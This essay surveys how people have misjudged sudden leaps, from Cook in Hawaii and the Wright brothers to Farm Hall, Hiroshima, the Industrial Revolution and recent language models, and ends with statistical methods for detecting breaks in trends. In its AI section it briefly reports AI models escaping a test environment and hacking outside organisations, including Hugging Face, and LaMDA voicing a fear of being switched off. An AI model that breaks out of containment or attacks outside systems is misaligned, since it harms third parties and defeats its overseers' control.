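Scholars have argued even more fiercely about whether Hawaiians took the British explorer James Cook for a god. Cook landed on the island of Hawaii during the Makahiki, a festival celebrating the yearly return of the god Lono. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that the priests received Cook as Lono because he came from the right direction at the right time. Soon after Cook left, a damaged mast forced him to turn back. On Sahlins's account, Cook's return upset the order of the ritual year and led to the fight in which Hawaiians killed him in February 1779.

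The Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere rejected this in 1992. He doubted that Hawaiians had created a European god and wrote that "the Europeans created him for them", as Clifford Geertz reported in The New York Review of Books. In Obeyesekere's version, which Times Higher Education summarises, practical-minded Hawaiians made Cook a chief because they wanted an ally against Maui.

Townsend's suspicion works less well here than it did in Mexico. Borofsky (1997), in *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins*, notes that if the British habitually imagined that islanders worshipped them, they should have reported it on the other islands Cook visited. But Sahlins and Obeyesekere agree that the British reported nothing of the kind elsewhere in Polynesia. Borofsky also found that Obeyesekere often misrepresented his sources. Geertz thought Sahlins's account markedly more persuasive, though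 suspiciously neat.

The two positions are also closer than they sound. Hawaiians may have believed that high chiefs were partly divine, in which case Cook could have been both a chief called Lono and a form of the god. This seems contradictory only if a being must be either human or divine, as most Europeans assumed. Much of the apparent credulity in Hawaii and Mexico may therefore come from translating *akua* or *teotl* as "god".

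Sahlins concluded that different cultures have different rationalities. Lukes (2000), in *Different Cultures, Different Rationalities*, prefers Sahlins's reading of the events but rejects this conclusion, because people in every culture try to understand the world correctly. The evidence favours Lukes. A priest who noticed that Cook's arrival matched the festival was inferring from what he saw which of the explanations he had fitted best, just as Herschel did when he decided that a moving object must be a comet.

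### Learning by trying things out

How long a wrong idea lasted depended largely on how easily people could test it. According to the friar Motolinía, the first Mexican villagers to see mounted Spaniards thought that horse and rider were one creature. He said that within days they had seen that "the man was a man and the horse a beast", and they named the horses after deer. Motolinía reached Mexico five years later, so his account is second-hand, but the villagers could hardly have gone on believing this after seeing a rider dismount. Astronomers, by contrast, recorded Uranus for ninety years without realising what it was, because they could learn so little from a single glance at a point of light.

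The Mexica also studied the Spaniards systematically. Moctezuma had lookouts on the coast from 1517, and when Cortés landed, he sent painters to record the number of men, horses and ships. Once the fighting began, the Mexica used captured lances and made extra-long spears to catch horsemen by surprise. They learned to zigzag their canoes so gunners could not aim at them, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. Captured crossbowmen either shot for them or taught them to shoot, but the bolts went astray. The Spaniards built a catapult that dropped its stone almost straight down, and Mexica witnesses remembered them quarrelling and jabbing their fingers in each other's faces.

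Sahlins, Obeyesekere and Townsend all discuss how people understood the newcomers, but understanding alone was of limited use. When the Mexica captured a cannon, they knew what it was for. They had no powder or shot, so they sank it in the lake to stop the Spaniards from getting it back.

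## How have contemporaries interpreted sudden leaps, from flight to AI?

People can misread a leap in their own town or profession as badly as one that comes from overseas. In 1904 and 1905, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew repeatedly over a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton, Ohio, beside a public road and an electric railway, but the local newspapers printed almost nothing about the flights.

### The Wright brothers

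The Wright brothers made their first powered flights on the coast of North Carolina on 17 December 1903, the longest covering 852 feet. The Associated Press's representative in Dayton turned the story down. According to Kelly's *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*, their neighbours mostly accepted the news without thinking that anything important had happened. One supposed that special conditions on the Carolina coast made flight possible only there. Others attributed the flights to a freak wind, or pointed out that people in Europe had been flying powered balloons for years.

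In the spring of 1904, the Wrights invited the Dayton and Cincinnati papers to watch a flight. At least a dozen reporters came. There was hardly any wind, the engine ran badly, and the machine travelled about sixty feet. One or two reporters returned the next day, but the engine failed again and none came back after that. By September the brothers were flying in circles, and on 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes.

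Luther Beard, managing editor of the *Dayton Journal*, often rode home on the same railway car as the brothers and felt sorry for them. When some schoolchildren told him about a five-minute flight, he asked Orville whether it was true. Orville said they often did that, so Beard decided it couldn't be much of a story. At the *Daily News*, people kept coming in to ask why the paper had nothing about the flights they had seen. "We just didn't believe it," the city editor told Kelly years later.

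Scientific American then treated this silence as evidence against the Wrights. Its article *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances* (January 1906) mocked a letter in which they had described their long flights to a French officer. The magazine had called the first flight in North Carolina a success in June 1904, but it doubted the distances the Wrights now claimed. Samuel Langley, who had government money, had never flown even a model more than a mile, and they were claiming 24. The article's main argument, reprinted in Van Hare's *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (2016), was that American reporters would surely have found out about such flights long before.

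The Dayton papers were silent because their editors didn't believe in the flights either, not because reporters had investigated and found nothing, so that argument was weak. Kelly suspects that even passengers who saw the aeroplane from the train persuaded themselves they hadn't, because a real one would have been in the newspapers. Each group treated the others' silence as independent evidence, although all of it came from the same assumption.

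A few people finally checked the Wrights' claims. *1906 Aero Club*, an online museum's account, describes how William Hammer, a founder of the Aero Club of America, went to Dayton, talked to the brothers and came home convinced. The club asked the Wrights for a statement, and in March they supplied one naming 17 witnesses. Scientific American sent questions to all 17 and received 11 replies. In April it published *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906), which dropped the word "fabled" from the title and accepted the flights. The reversal took twelve weeks, and the editors could have written to Dayton before printing the first article.

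The Wrights made their claims harder to check than necessary. By the end of 1905 they were trying to sell a machine that no patent yet protected, so they withheld photographs and details. They also did not fly between October 1905 and May 1908, so sceptics could not watch a flight in those years. Kelly, their authorised biographer, considers their secrecy a myth that embarrassed journalists adopted afterwards. He is right about 1904, when the press had an open invitation, but not about the later years.

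When the brothers started again in North Carolina, the newspapers made the opposite mistake. Many printed stories of fantastic flights before the aeroplane was unpacked, according to East Carolina University, and the sensation drew reporters from as far away as London.

Doubt among specialists ended that summer in France, where Wilbur gave public demonstrations. French pilots were afraid to tilt their aircraft, so they kept the wings level and skidded through turns with the rudder. Wilbur banked steeply and flew wherever he liked. In September Léon Delagrange set a French record of just under 30 minutes, and two weeks later Wilbur stayed up for an hour and a half (both times from Van Hare). Wilbur's turns probably impressed the pilots more than his endurance did, because they had been struggling to turn and could see that he had solved the problem.

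### An evening at Farm Hall

In August 1945 the Allies were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house fitted with hidden microphones. Most of them had spent the war studying uranium, so few people were better qualified to judge the news from Hiroshima. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* records their conversations through the night of 6 August.

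When a British officer told Otto Hahn that the BBC had reported an atomic bomb, Hahn, who had helped to discover fission, felt personally responsible for the deaths. He then told the others. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, said he didn't believe a word of it, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker doubted that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. Hahn had expected such a weapon to take another twenty years, but he seems to have accepted the report, since he told Heisenberg, in extracts printed by Physics Today, that they were all second-raters.

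Heisenberg's disbelief came from thinking that the Allies might have ten tons of slightly enriched uranium, but could not have ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn replied that he thought a bomb needed very little. The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms, so if Heisenberg had ten tons in mind, he was overestimating the amount needed by a factor of 200. Frisch and Peierls had underestimated the amount in 1940.

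The official announcement at nine o'clock convinced the group that the news was true, and they began asking how the Allies had done it. Paul Harteck suggested mass spectrographs, machines that sort atoms by weight. If each produced a milligram of uranium-235 a day, he said, the Allies could have used a hundred thousand of them. That would yield 100 grams a day, enough for 50 kilograms in about 500 days. Ten tons would have taken more than 270 years. Whether the method was practical therefore depended on the critical mass, which Heisenberg put in kilograms in a lecture to his colleagues a week later. The group's guesses about method were also good. The Americans had used large machines roughly like those Harteck described, along with diffusion, which Karl Wirtz proposed.

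Before midnight the men were also explaining why Germany had failed. Harteck said the Americans had a hundred times as many people. Heisenberg said that nobody in 1942 would have had the courage to ask the government for 120,000 workers, and that the state had not trusted its scientists. Kurt Diebner blamed officials who wanted immediate results, and Wirtz blamed Diebner. Weizsäcker offered the most flattering explanation, that the physicists, on principle, had not wanted to succeed. Hahn did not believe him. Erich Bagge later called the idea absurd, since it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of everyone.

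By the next day, Weizsäcker was predicting that historians would say the Germans under Hitler had developed a peaceful uranium engine while the Americans and the English built a ghastly weapon. In fact, the German reactor had never sustained a chain reaction.

Heisenberg's memory is harder to assess. On the evening of the 6th, he recalled that about a year earlier someone from the Foreign Office had asked whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had said no with complete conviction. On the 7th, he recalled telling an SS official in July 1944 that an American bomb was absolutely possible. He may have given both answers, because one question concerned an imminent attack and the other a bomb at some future date. But if he had thought an American bomb so likely in 1944, his reaction at dinner is hard to understand.

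The men were partly rehearsing what they would tell others. Walther Gerlach warned that they must not say in front of Englishmen that they should have tried harder, and several worried about being blamed at home. Their first reactions are therefore better evidence of what they had believed than the explanations they gave a few hours later.

### What the Japanese physicists could measure

Physicists in Japan had the same doubts. Shimizu (1982), in *Historical Sketch of the Scientific Field Survey in Hiroshima*, recalls that the nuclear group at Kyoto University could not at first believe in an atomic bomb, because separating enough uranium-235 would take an unimaginably large organisation. Six months earlier, a physicist in Hiroshima had dismissed talk of such bombs as wishful thinking (Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documenting Hiroshima of 1945*).

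Yoshio Nishina had particular reason for doubt. He had led the Japanese army's research on an atomic bomb, and his team had concluded that one was possible in theory but not in practice (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Yoshio Nishina*). They tried to enrich uranium anyway but never succeeded (Mizukawa, *Striving to fill voids in Hiroshima, evidence of victims remains*). Yet when Nishina saw President Truman's statement on 7 August, he told the government that it was credible.

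Nishina entered Hiroshima the next day with an army survey team. His evidence included the effects of radiation on human bones and on X-ray film (Nishina Memorial Foundation's *Yoshio Nishina*). Radiation can darken such film even inside its wrapping. On 10 August the team concluded that the bomb was atomic.

The Kyoto group made more detailed measurements. They reached Hiroshima at noon on the 10th, collected soil and were back in their laboratory the next day. Their Geiger counter registered 18 counts a minute with no sample under it. Soil from within a few hundred metres of the centre of the explosion gave 70 to 80, while soil from 2.5 kilometres away gave nothing unusual.

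This was not yet proof, because a very large ordinary bomb might have scattered radioactive dust. A second party therefore gathered several hundred more samples. One was a magnet from an electricity meter near the centre, which gave 374 counts a minute. When the physicists ground a millimetre off its surface, the reading stayed the same. Dust would have come off with the surface, so the metal itself must have become radioactive, as it does when neutrons strike it. They also tested sulphur from the insulators on electricity poles. It was nearly three times as radioactive 250 metres from the centre as at 800 metres, which suggested that the neutrons had come from the same place as the blast.

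Within about ten days of the bombing, the group concluded that the weapon was a uranium fission bomb equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT. Modern estimates are around 15,000 tons.

The physicists at Farm Hall and in Kyoto understood fission, but both groups misjudged the industrial effort because they based their estimates on what their own countries could manage. The Germans had only a radio and had to decide whether to trust the announcement, while the Kyoto group could test both the announcement and the most plausible alternative. Nishina accepted Truman's claim before he had any physical evidence, then used his measurements to confirm it. All three groups recovered quickly because they already had the idea of an atomic bomb, unlike the people who had to invent a new category for what they saw.

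### The Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution took generations, and most people who lived through it did not notice. Wrigley writes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that a man in the street in the 1790s knew there was a revolution in France but would have been astonished to hear that he was living in one himself. The leading economists of the time, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, all ruled out the kind of lasting growth that was about to happen.

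Their reasoning began with land. Crops, wool, timber and the charcoal for smelting iron all came from plants, so making more iron required more woodland and left less land for food. As the population grew, farmers would have to use poorer soil or work the good soil harder, and each extra worker would add less than the last. Wages and profits would fall until growth stopped.

Smith's example was Holland, which was richer than England for its size and had lower interest rates. The Dutch government could borrow at 2 percent and private borrowers at 3, compared with 3 percent and between 3.5 and 4.5 percent in England. Smith took the low rates as a sign that the Dutch were running out of profitable investments, and he expected the same to happen in England. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the comparison was sound. About 40 percent of England's workers were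 in agriculture in 1800, roughly the same share as in Holland in the 1670s, and Dutch growth had levelled off.

Coal saved England from the same fate. By Wrigley's figures, all the plants in Britain could capture energy equal to at most 40 million tons of coal a year, and people could use only part of that. British mines were already producing more than 20 million tons a year in the early nineteenth century, and by 1913 they produced 287 million. Coal replaced wood as a source of heat, and once steam engines could turn heat into motion, it began to replace horses too. The economists had correctly described an economy that depended on the land, but Britain's dependence was ending as they wrote.

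Later research partly excuses them. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per head rose by 87 percent between 1760 and 1831. By Wrigley's calculation, the growth rates that Nicholas Crafts published in 1985 imply a rise of only 29 percent:

| Period | Yearly growth in output per head | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 0.31% | 220 |
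| 1760–80 | 0.01% | 6,900 |
| 1780–1801 | 0.35% | 200 |
| 1801–31 | 0.52% | 130 |

Antràs and Voth (2000), in *Productivity Growth during the English Industrial Revolution*, used different sources and also found slow progress, with productivity growth close to zero from 1770 to 1800 and faster afterwards. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, reviewed the newer evidence and again found a gradual acceleration instead of a take-off.

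Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, in the middle of two decades when output per head hardly rose, so he could not have found a break in the trend even with perfect national statistics. Ricardo had less excuse for missing the change in 1817, when growth was a little faster and steam engines were common.

It also covers only the figures. People could see the coal and the cotton mills, and the cotton industry was growing far faster than the economy as a whole. Someone who asked whether anything was loosening the limit that land set on growth, rather than just whether the nation was getting richer faster, might have suspected that the old pattern was about to fail. But probably no one could have justified more than a suspicion. Wrigley argues that the Industrial Revolution was remarkable because growth didn't stop, and contemporaries could learn that only by waiting. In the middle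 of the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill was still worrying about the supply of land.

### ELIZA, move 37 and LaMDA

People have overestimated AI as readily as they have underestimated it. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords and turned the user's statements into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists imagined computers treating hundreds of patients an hour.

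ELIZA answered remarks that contained none of its keywords with stock phrases such as "Please go on", which suggests that it did not understand its users. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related point about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He calls it "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence" in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

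Fifty years after ELIZA, professional commentators briefly made the opposite error and underestimated a program. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that one commentator took it for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version, was puzzled at first and then called the move beautiful.

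The stone proved valuable and AlphaGo won, though calling the move a mistake had implied that the stone would be useless. But strangeness was not a reliable sign of brilliance. In the fourth game, Lee played a move to which AlphaGo had given an equally low probability. The program responded with a series of odd moves that were mistakes, and it lost. Disputes over whether a move was a mistake are short in Go because each game ends with a winner.

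In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. His main evidence was conversations in which LaMDA's output described it as a person and expressed a fear of being switched off. Google replied that the evidence did not support his claim, and later fired him.

Google was right about the evidence. A model trained on human writing would probably produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything, so they hardly favour either answer. The writer Janelle Shane illustrated this by getting another language model, GPT-3, to describe being a squirrel. But this does not prove that LaMDA felt nothing. Neither Lemoine's claim nor its denial predicted anything that an agreed test could check.

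### Autocomplete, tool, mind or alien?

Other descriptions of language models have made predictions, at least loosely, and events since 2022 allow a rough comparison.

Critics who call the models autocomplete mean that they only continue text in plausible ways. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and several co-authors called them "stochastic parrots", which stitch together phrases without reference to meaning. If this view is right, we should expect models to produce fluent nonsense, and they often have, including court cases that never happened. The view also explains LaMDA's remarks about itself better than Lemoine's claim that it was sentient.

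If language models could only recombine what people had written, we would expect them to have contributed little that was new. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that they had memorised nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery. There was already one counterexample from 2023, when Google DeepMind used a language model, inside a larger search program, to improve on the best known solutions to a problem in combinatorics.

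"Autocomplete" described the models of 2022 better than those of 2026. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up a calculation used in training the company's models, cutting the training time by 1 percent. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* lists mathematical problems that AI helped to solve in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, to which Claude helped find a counterexample. METR suggests that changes in training may explain this progress. Early models learned mainly to imitate human text, while later ones also practised on problems whose answers a computer could check.

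Calling AI a tool implies that it does what its user directs, that its results depend on the user's skill, and that someone is to blame for its accidents. The strongest recent evidence against this view comes from security tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had got out of a closed test environment and hacked several outside organisations. An unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

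Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the Hugging Face break-in showed only incompetence, because engineers know how to isolate a system and had failed to do it. He has a good case about the cause. Proper isolation would probably have prevented the break-in, and other experts thought the models were simply carrying out their instructions as efficiently as they could. Still, few tools need isolating because they might attack strangers during a routine job, and nobody had chosen the methods these models used to pursue the goals people gave them.

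Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis also fits the description only in part. METR quotes the company's account of one result, in which a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. That is far less direction than a tool usually needs, but METR cautions that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

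AI's impressive results in one area have been a poor guide to its abilities in others. In July 2026, when AI was already solving open problems in mathematics, the best model scored 30.2 percent on the latest ARC-AGI test, a set of visual puzzles that require learning new rules. People score close to 100 percent. Those who think of a language model as a mind like their own do not expect such a gap, because a person who can do research mathematics can also solve simple visual puzzles.

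Others describe the models as alien, meaning capable but unlike us, and often cite AlphaGo's Move 37. This description predicted the models' uneven abilities, and solutions that no human would have tried, better than its rivals did. But it fits almost any list of strengths and failures, so nobody could have used it in 2022 to predict that difficult proofs would come before visual puzzles. It can also mislead, because the models learned from human writing and have picked up many human habits and errors.

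### Has a singularity begun?

The disagreement intensified in the summer of 2026, when Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that AI might have reached the singularity. The term usually means a point beyond which people can no longer predict or control technological progress. Musk cited the break-ins and the newly solved mathematical problems. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested more cautiously that the world was in the early stages of the singularity.

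Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, called the idea laughable. He takes the singularity to mean a step beyond artificial general intelligence. He and the AI researcher Miles Brundage had listed ten tasks that an AI should perform as well as the best human experts before it deserves to be called even an artificial general intelligence. They include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, drafting a legal brief without inventing cases and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

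Much of this dispute is about what the word means. A surprising breakthrough is some evidence that progress has become hard to predict, but it cannot show that AI has surpassed experts at everything. Likewise, a bad screenplay would count against Musk's claim only on Marcus's definition. The two sides disagree less about whether AI is improving AI. Crowcroft dismissed Musk's claim as hype but agreed that AI was slowly becoming the main means of improving AI, which he compared to people's earlier use of tools to make better tools, from flint onwards.

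Seth doubts that anyone could recognise a singularity while living through it, because every point on an exponential curve feels like a turning point. This is a good reason not to rely on the feeling, but it doesn't rule out detecting a change in the growth rate.

Some enthusiasts, meanwhile, have overestimated progress, much as the newspapers did in May 1908. In August 2026 the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would solve about 99 percent of the current questions in mathematics by the end of the year. By early December it had solved some of the most famous ones, but the majority of the questions were still open.

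## How can a break in a trend be detected while it is happening?

Anyone watching a trend for a change in its growth rate has to decide how much evidence to wait for. Ordinary noise also produces unusually good months, so reacting to the first one will often raise a false alarm, while waiting for certainty may delay detection by years. No method avoids this trade-off, but statisticians can measure it.

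Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the example of a series whose average rises after the 500th reading by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a chart. With one setting, a standard method detects the change 60 readings later. A more sensitive setting would detect it sooner, but would already have given a false alarm at reading 112. Many historical records of technology have only one reading a year, so a delay of 60 readings would mean 60 years.

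### Adding up small surprises

The method in this example is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Earlier factory inspectors had compared only the latest reading with a fixed limit. That works for a large jump, but it wastes the evidence from a small change that lasts. Page's rule keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the progress made in month t and k is a reference value. The alarm goes off when the running total, S, reaches a chosen level, h. S can never fall below zero, so years of slow progress don't build up a deficit that later fast months would have to cancel.

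Suppose that progress has averaged one unit a month and an observer wants to know if it has risen to two. The usual choice for k is halfway between, at 1.5. At the old pace, the total tends to lose half a unit a month and stays near zero. At the new pace it gains half a unit a month, so it takes about eight months to reach an h of 4. In this invented series, the pace doubles in month 5:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
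|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, x | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Total, S | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

The alarm goes off in month 11, the seventh month at the faster pace. The total was last at zero in month 4, which correctly dates the change to month 5. With an h of 2, the alarm would have come in month 7.

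The earlier alarm has a price. SAS, which makes statistical software, publishes the average waiting times for Page's rule. If the monthly noise has a standard deviation of one unit, they are:

| Alarm level, h | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months to detect a doubling | 4.5 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| Months between false alarms | 39 | 118 | 335 | 931 | 2,553 |

Raising the alarm threshold h by one unit delays detection by two more months and cuts the rate of false alarms to about a third. At an h of 4, a false alarm comes about once in 28 years, which seems acceptable for a single metric. But someone watching twenty unrelated metrics would get one about every 17 months.

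Small changes take much longer to detect. If the pace rises only from 1 to 1.5, the total has no upward drift and reaches 4 only through noise, which takes 27 months on average. If the pace triples, the average is just over three months.

When readings are independent and the observer knows how they behave before and after the change, hardly any improvement on Page's rule is possible. Xie and colleagues give the shortest achievable delay, when false alarms are rare, as roughly:

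delay ≈ log(time between false alarms) / D

D measures how different the new readings are from the old ones. For ordinary bell-shaped noise, it is the square of the change in pace divided by twice the variance of the noise. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise therefore makes the shortest possible delay four times as long. Breaks in technology trends are probably harder to detect, because Farmer and Lafond found that good years tend to follow good years. A run of good years can set off the alarm without any lasting change, so false alarms would be more common than the table shows.

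### How probable is a break?

An alarm does not tell the observer how likely it is that the trend has changed. Bayesian methods do, if the observer can say beforehand how often changes happen. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, follow the run length, r, which is the time since the last change. Each month they update a weight for every possible run length:

P(rₜ, x₁…xₜ) = Σ P(rₜ | rₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ | rₜ₋₁, x₁…xₜ₋₁) · P(rₜ₋₁, x₁…xₜ₋₁)

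The first term is the chance that the run continued or ended, the middle term is how well the forecast based on that run length matched the new reading, and the last term is last month's weight. The run length r grows by one if the run continued and returns to zero if it ended. Dividing each weight by the total of all the weights gives a probability. When readings stop fitting the forecast from a long run, the weight moves to short run lengths.

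A simpler version, for a single change between two known paces, works for the series above. An observer who assumes a 1 percent chance each month that the pace will double would put the probability that it has doubled at 2 percent after month 4 and 29 percent after month 7. The probability drops to 22 percent after the poor reading in month 8, then reaches 75 percent in month 11, when Page's alarm goes off. An observer who assumed a 0.1 percent chance each month would put it at only 22 percent by then. Two careful people can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same eleven readings, and nobody knows the right starting figure for a new technology.

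### Choosing the date afterwards

In this example, a total of 4 on Page's rule means that the readings since the best-fitting start date are e⁴, or about 55, times as likely at the new pace as at the old one. Even so, the rule has about a 30 percent chance of giving a false alarm over ten years without any change, because it uses whichever start date gives the strongest evidence of a change. If someone had named the start date in advance, an unchanged trend would have less than a 2 percent chance of ever producing evidence this strong.

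People make the same mistake when they pick the point where a finished chart seems to bend and then test whthe slopes on either side differ. The ordinary test assumes that the date was chosen independently of the data, such as the day a hospital changed its policy. If the date came from the chart, the bend should instead be compared with the sharpest bend in each of many series that contain no break, since those can also look impressive by chance.

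A statistical test can leave some doubt about a widely accepted break in a trend, even with decades of data. Economists generally agree that growth in American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, slowed in the early 1970s and sped up in the mid-1990s. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, tested about 55 years of productivity data for a break at an unknown date. For businesses outside farming, a series without a break would produce a result as strong as theirs about 10 percent of the time. With farms included, the figure was about 1 percent. Some of the doubt arises because the test looks for a single break, while the series probably had two that partly cancelled out.

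### A simulated acceleration in AI

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested how soon an observer could detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which a model scores about 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability.

The researchers simulated data in which capability grew steadily until the start of 2027 and twice as fast after that. In their example settings, 600 models come out over ten years, or five a month, and each has scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They estimated the models' capabilities from these scores alone. They then fitted two joined straight lines to the estimates for the best models, and estimated from the data where the lines met. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a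 set factor.

This method detected the doubling after about three months. Noise had the largest effect on the delay. An eightfold increase in noise made the delay 4.1 times as long, on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

When the invented data contained no acceleration, the method also gave a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the conditions. If an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI progress has doubled its pace, an alarm should raise that estimate only to about 23 percent, even if the method never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. They were surprised to find that the size of the acceleration made little difference to how quickly the method detected it. A good detector should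 find an eightfold acceleration much sooner than a doubling, so some of the quick detections may have been luck.

The three-month figure also depends on the simulation's assumption that each model lands a little above or below the trend, independently of the others. After the pace changes, the gap between the old trend and the new models widens every month while the noise stays the same size. Each month's contribution to the evidence depends on the square of the gap, so the total evidence grows roughly with the cube of time. On this reasoning, eight times as much noise should make the delay four times as long (8^(2/3) = 4), which is close to what the researchers found.

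If shocks are instead permanent, as Farmer and Lafond assumed for the costs of technologies, noise builds up along with progress. The delay then grows with the square of the noise, so eight times as much noise would make it 64 times as long. AI is probably in between, because a badly trained model doesn't necessarily hold back its successors, but a better training method helps all of them.

Real data are also scarcer than simulated data, and they arrive later. Ho and colleagues had 179 real models to work with, and for an outsider the three months would start only when the faster progress appeared in released models.

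### Why the newest readings are the hardest to interpret

A jump in level can set off an alarm meant to detect a change of pace. In the example of Page's rule, a single month with six units of progress takes the total from zero to 4.5. The total then tends to fall by half a unit a month if the jump was a one-off, or rise by half a unit a month if the pace has also doubled. One month after the jump, the two paths are one unit apart on average, which is no more than the monthly noise. After four months they are four units apart, while the accumulated noise is only two units, so the observer can begin to tell them apart.

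Economists face this problem every year with productivity. Edge and colleagues found that professional forecasts of its long-run growth closely follow a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (actual growth − old estimate)

The rule treats most of any surprise as temporary. If the true growth rate rises from 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year and stays there, the estimate, ignoring noise, is 1.6 percent after one year, about 2.0 after five and 2.2 after ten. A number larger than 0.115 would make the estimate catch up faster, but would also make it swing more with each good or bad year.

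Detecting a break late can lead to bad policy. According to Edge and colleagues, the US president's Council of Economic Advisers put trend growth at 2.8 percent in 1970 and did not lower it to 1.5 percent until 1979, several years after the slowdown. Economists widely believe that this kind of mistake led policymakers to keep interest rates too low, which added to the inflation of the 1970s.

### The productivity boom of the 1990s

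When productivity sped up again in the mid-1990s, the first official figures hid it. In January 1997, they implied that productivity had grown by 0.7 percent in 1996. Two years later, the figure for the same year was 2.5 percent. The table compares the average forecast of long-run growth in a survey of professional forecasters with what Edge and colleagues' rule would have given:

| Estimate made early in | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
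|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Rule, using figures available then | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Rule, using revised figures from 2004 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

The forecasters became slightly more pessimistic just as the boom was starting, and became much more optimistic only in 2000. Edge and colleagues emphasise the role of data revisions, which explain the dip in 1997 and much of the leap in 2000. But even with the 2004 figures, the rule's estimate would have risen by only a tenth of a percentage point between 1995 and 1999. Growth varied so much from year to year that better statistics alone would not have revealed the boom early.

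Other data could have helped detect the shift to faster productivity growth. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, November 2006) combines productivity with workers' pay and consumer spending, both per hour of work. All three should grow at the same rate in the long run, but their short-term noise differs, so a change that appears in all of them is more likely to be real. The model assumes that the economy is always in either a fast state, with trend growth of 2.9 percent, or a slow one, with 1.3 percent. With only the data available at the time, the model's estimated probability of fast growth would have risen distinctly by 1998 and almost matched the hindsight estimate by 1999. Economists widely accepted the shift only during the recession of 2001, when productivity held up better than they expected. In a related paper, Kahn and Rich report that productivity data alone would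 not have been enough.

Kahn and Rich designed the model after the boom, so this was a test on a known event. The next change in trend was a fairer test. In the third quarter of 2005, the model's probability of slow growth began to rise because pay was growing slowly. Government statisticians then revised the pay figures upwards, the probability fell below 5 percent, and Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm". Five years later, their paper *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (2011) dated the return of slow growth to 2004. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), which uses the same model, dates it to about 2005. By either date, the 2005 warning was correct, and the revised pay figures had led Kahn and Rich to dismiss it.

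The model later made the opposite mistake. In 2021 the upheaval of the pandemic looked like the start of faster growth, but that impression faded within a year. In late 2024 the estimated probability of fast growth rose to 41 percent. Much of that rise came from statisticians' revisions to figures going back to 2018.

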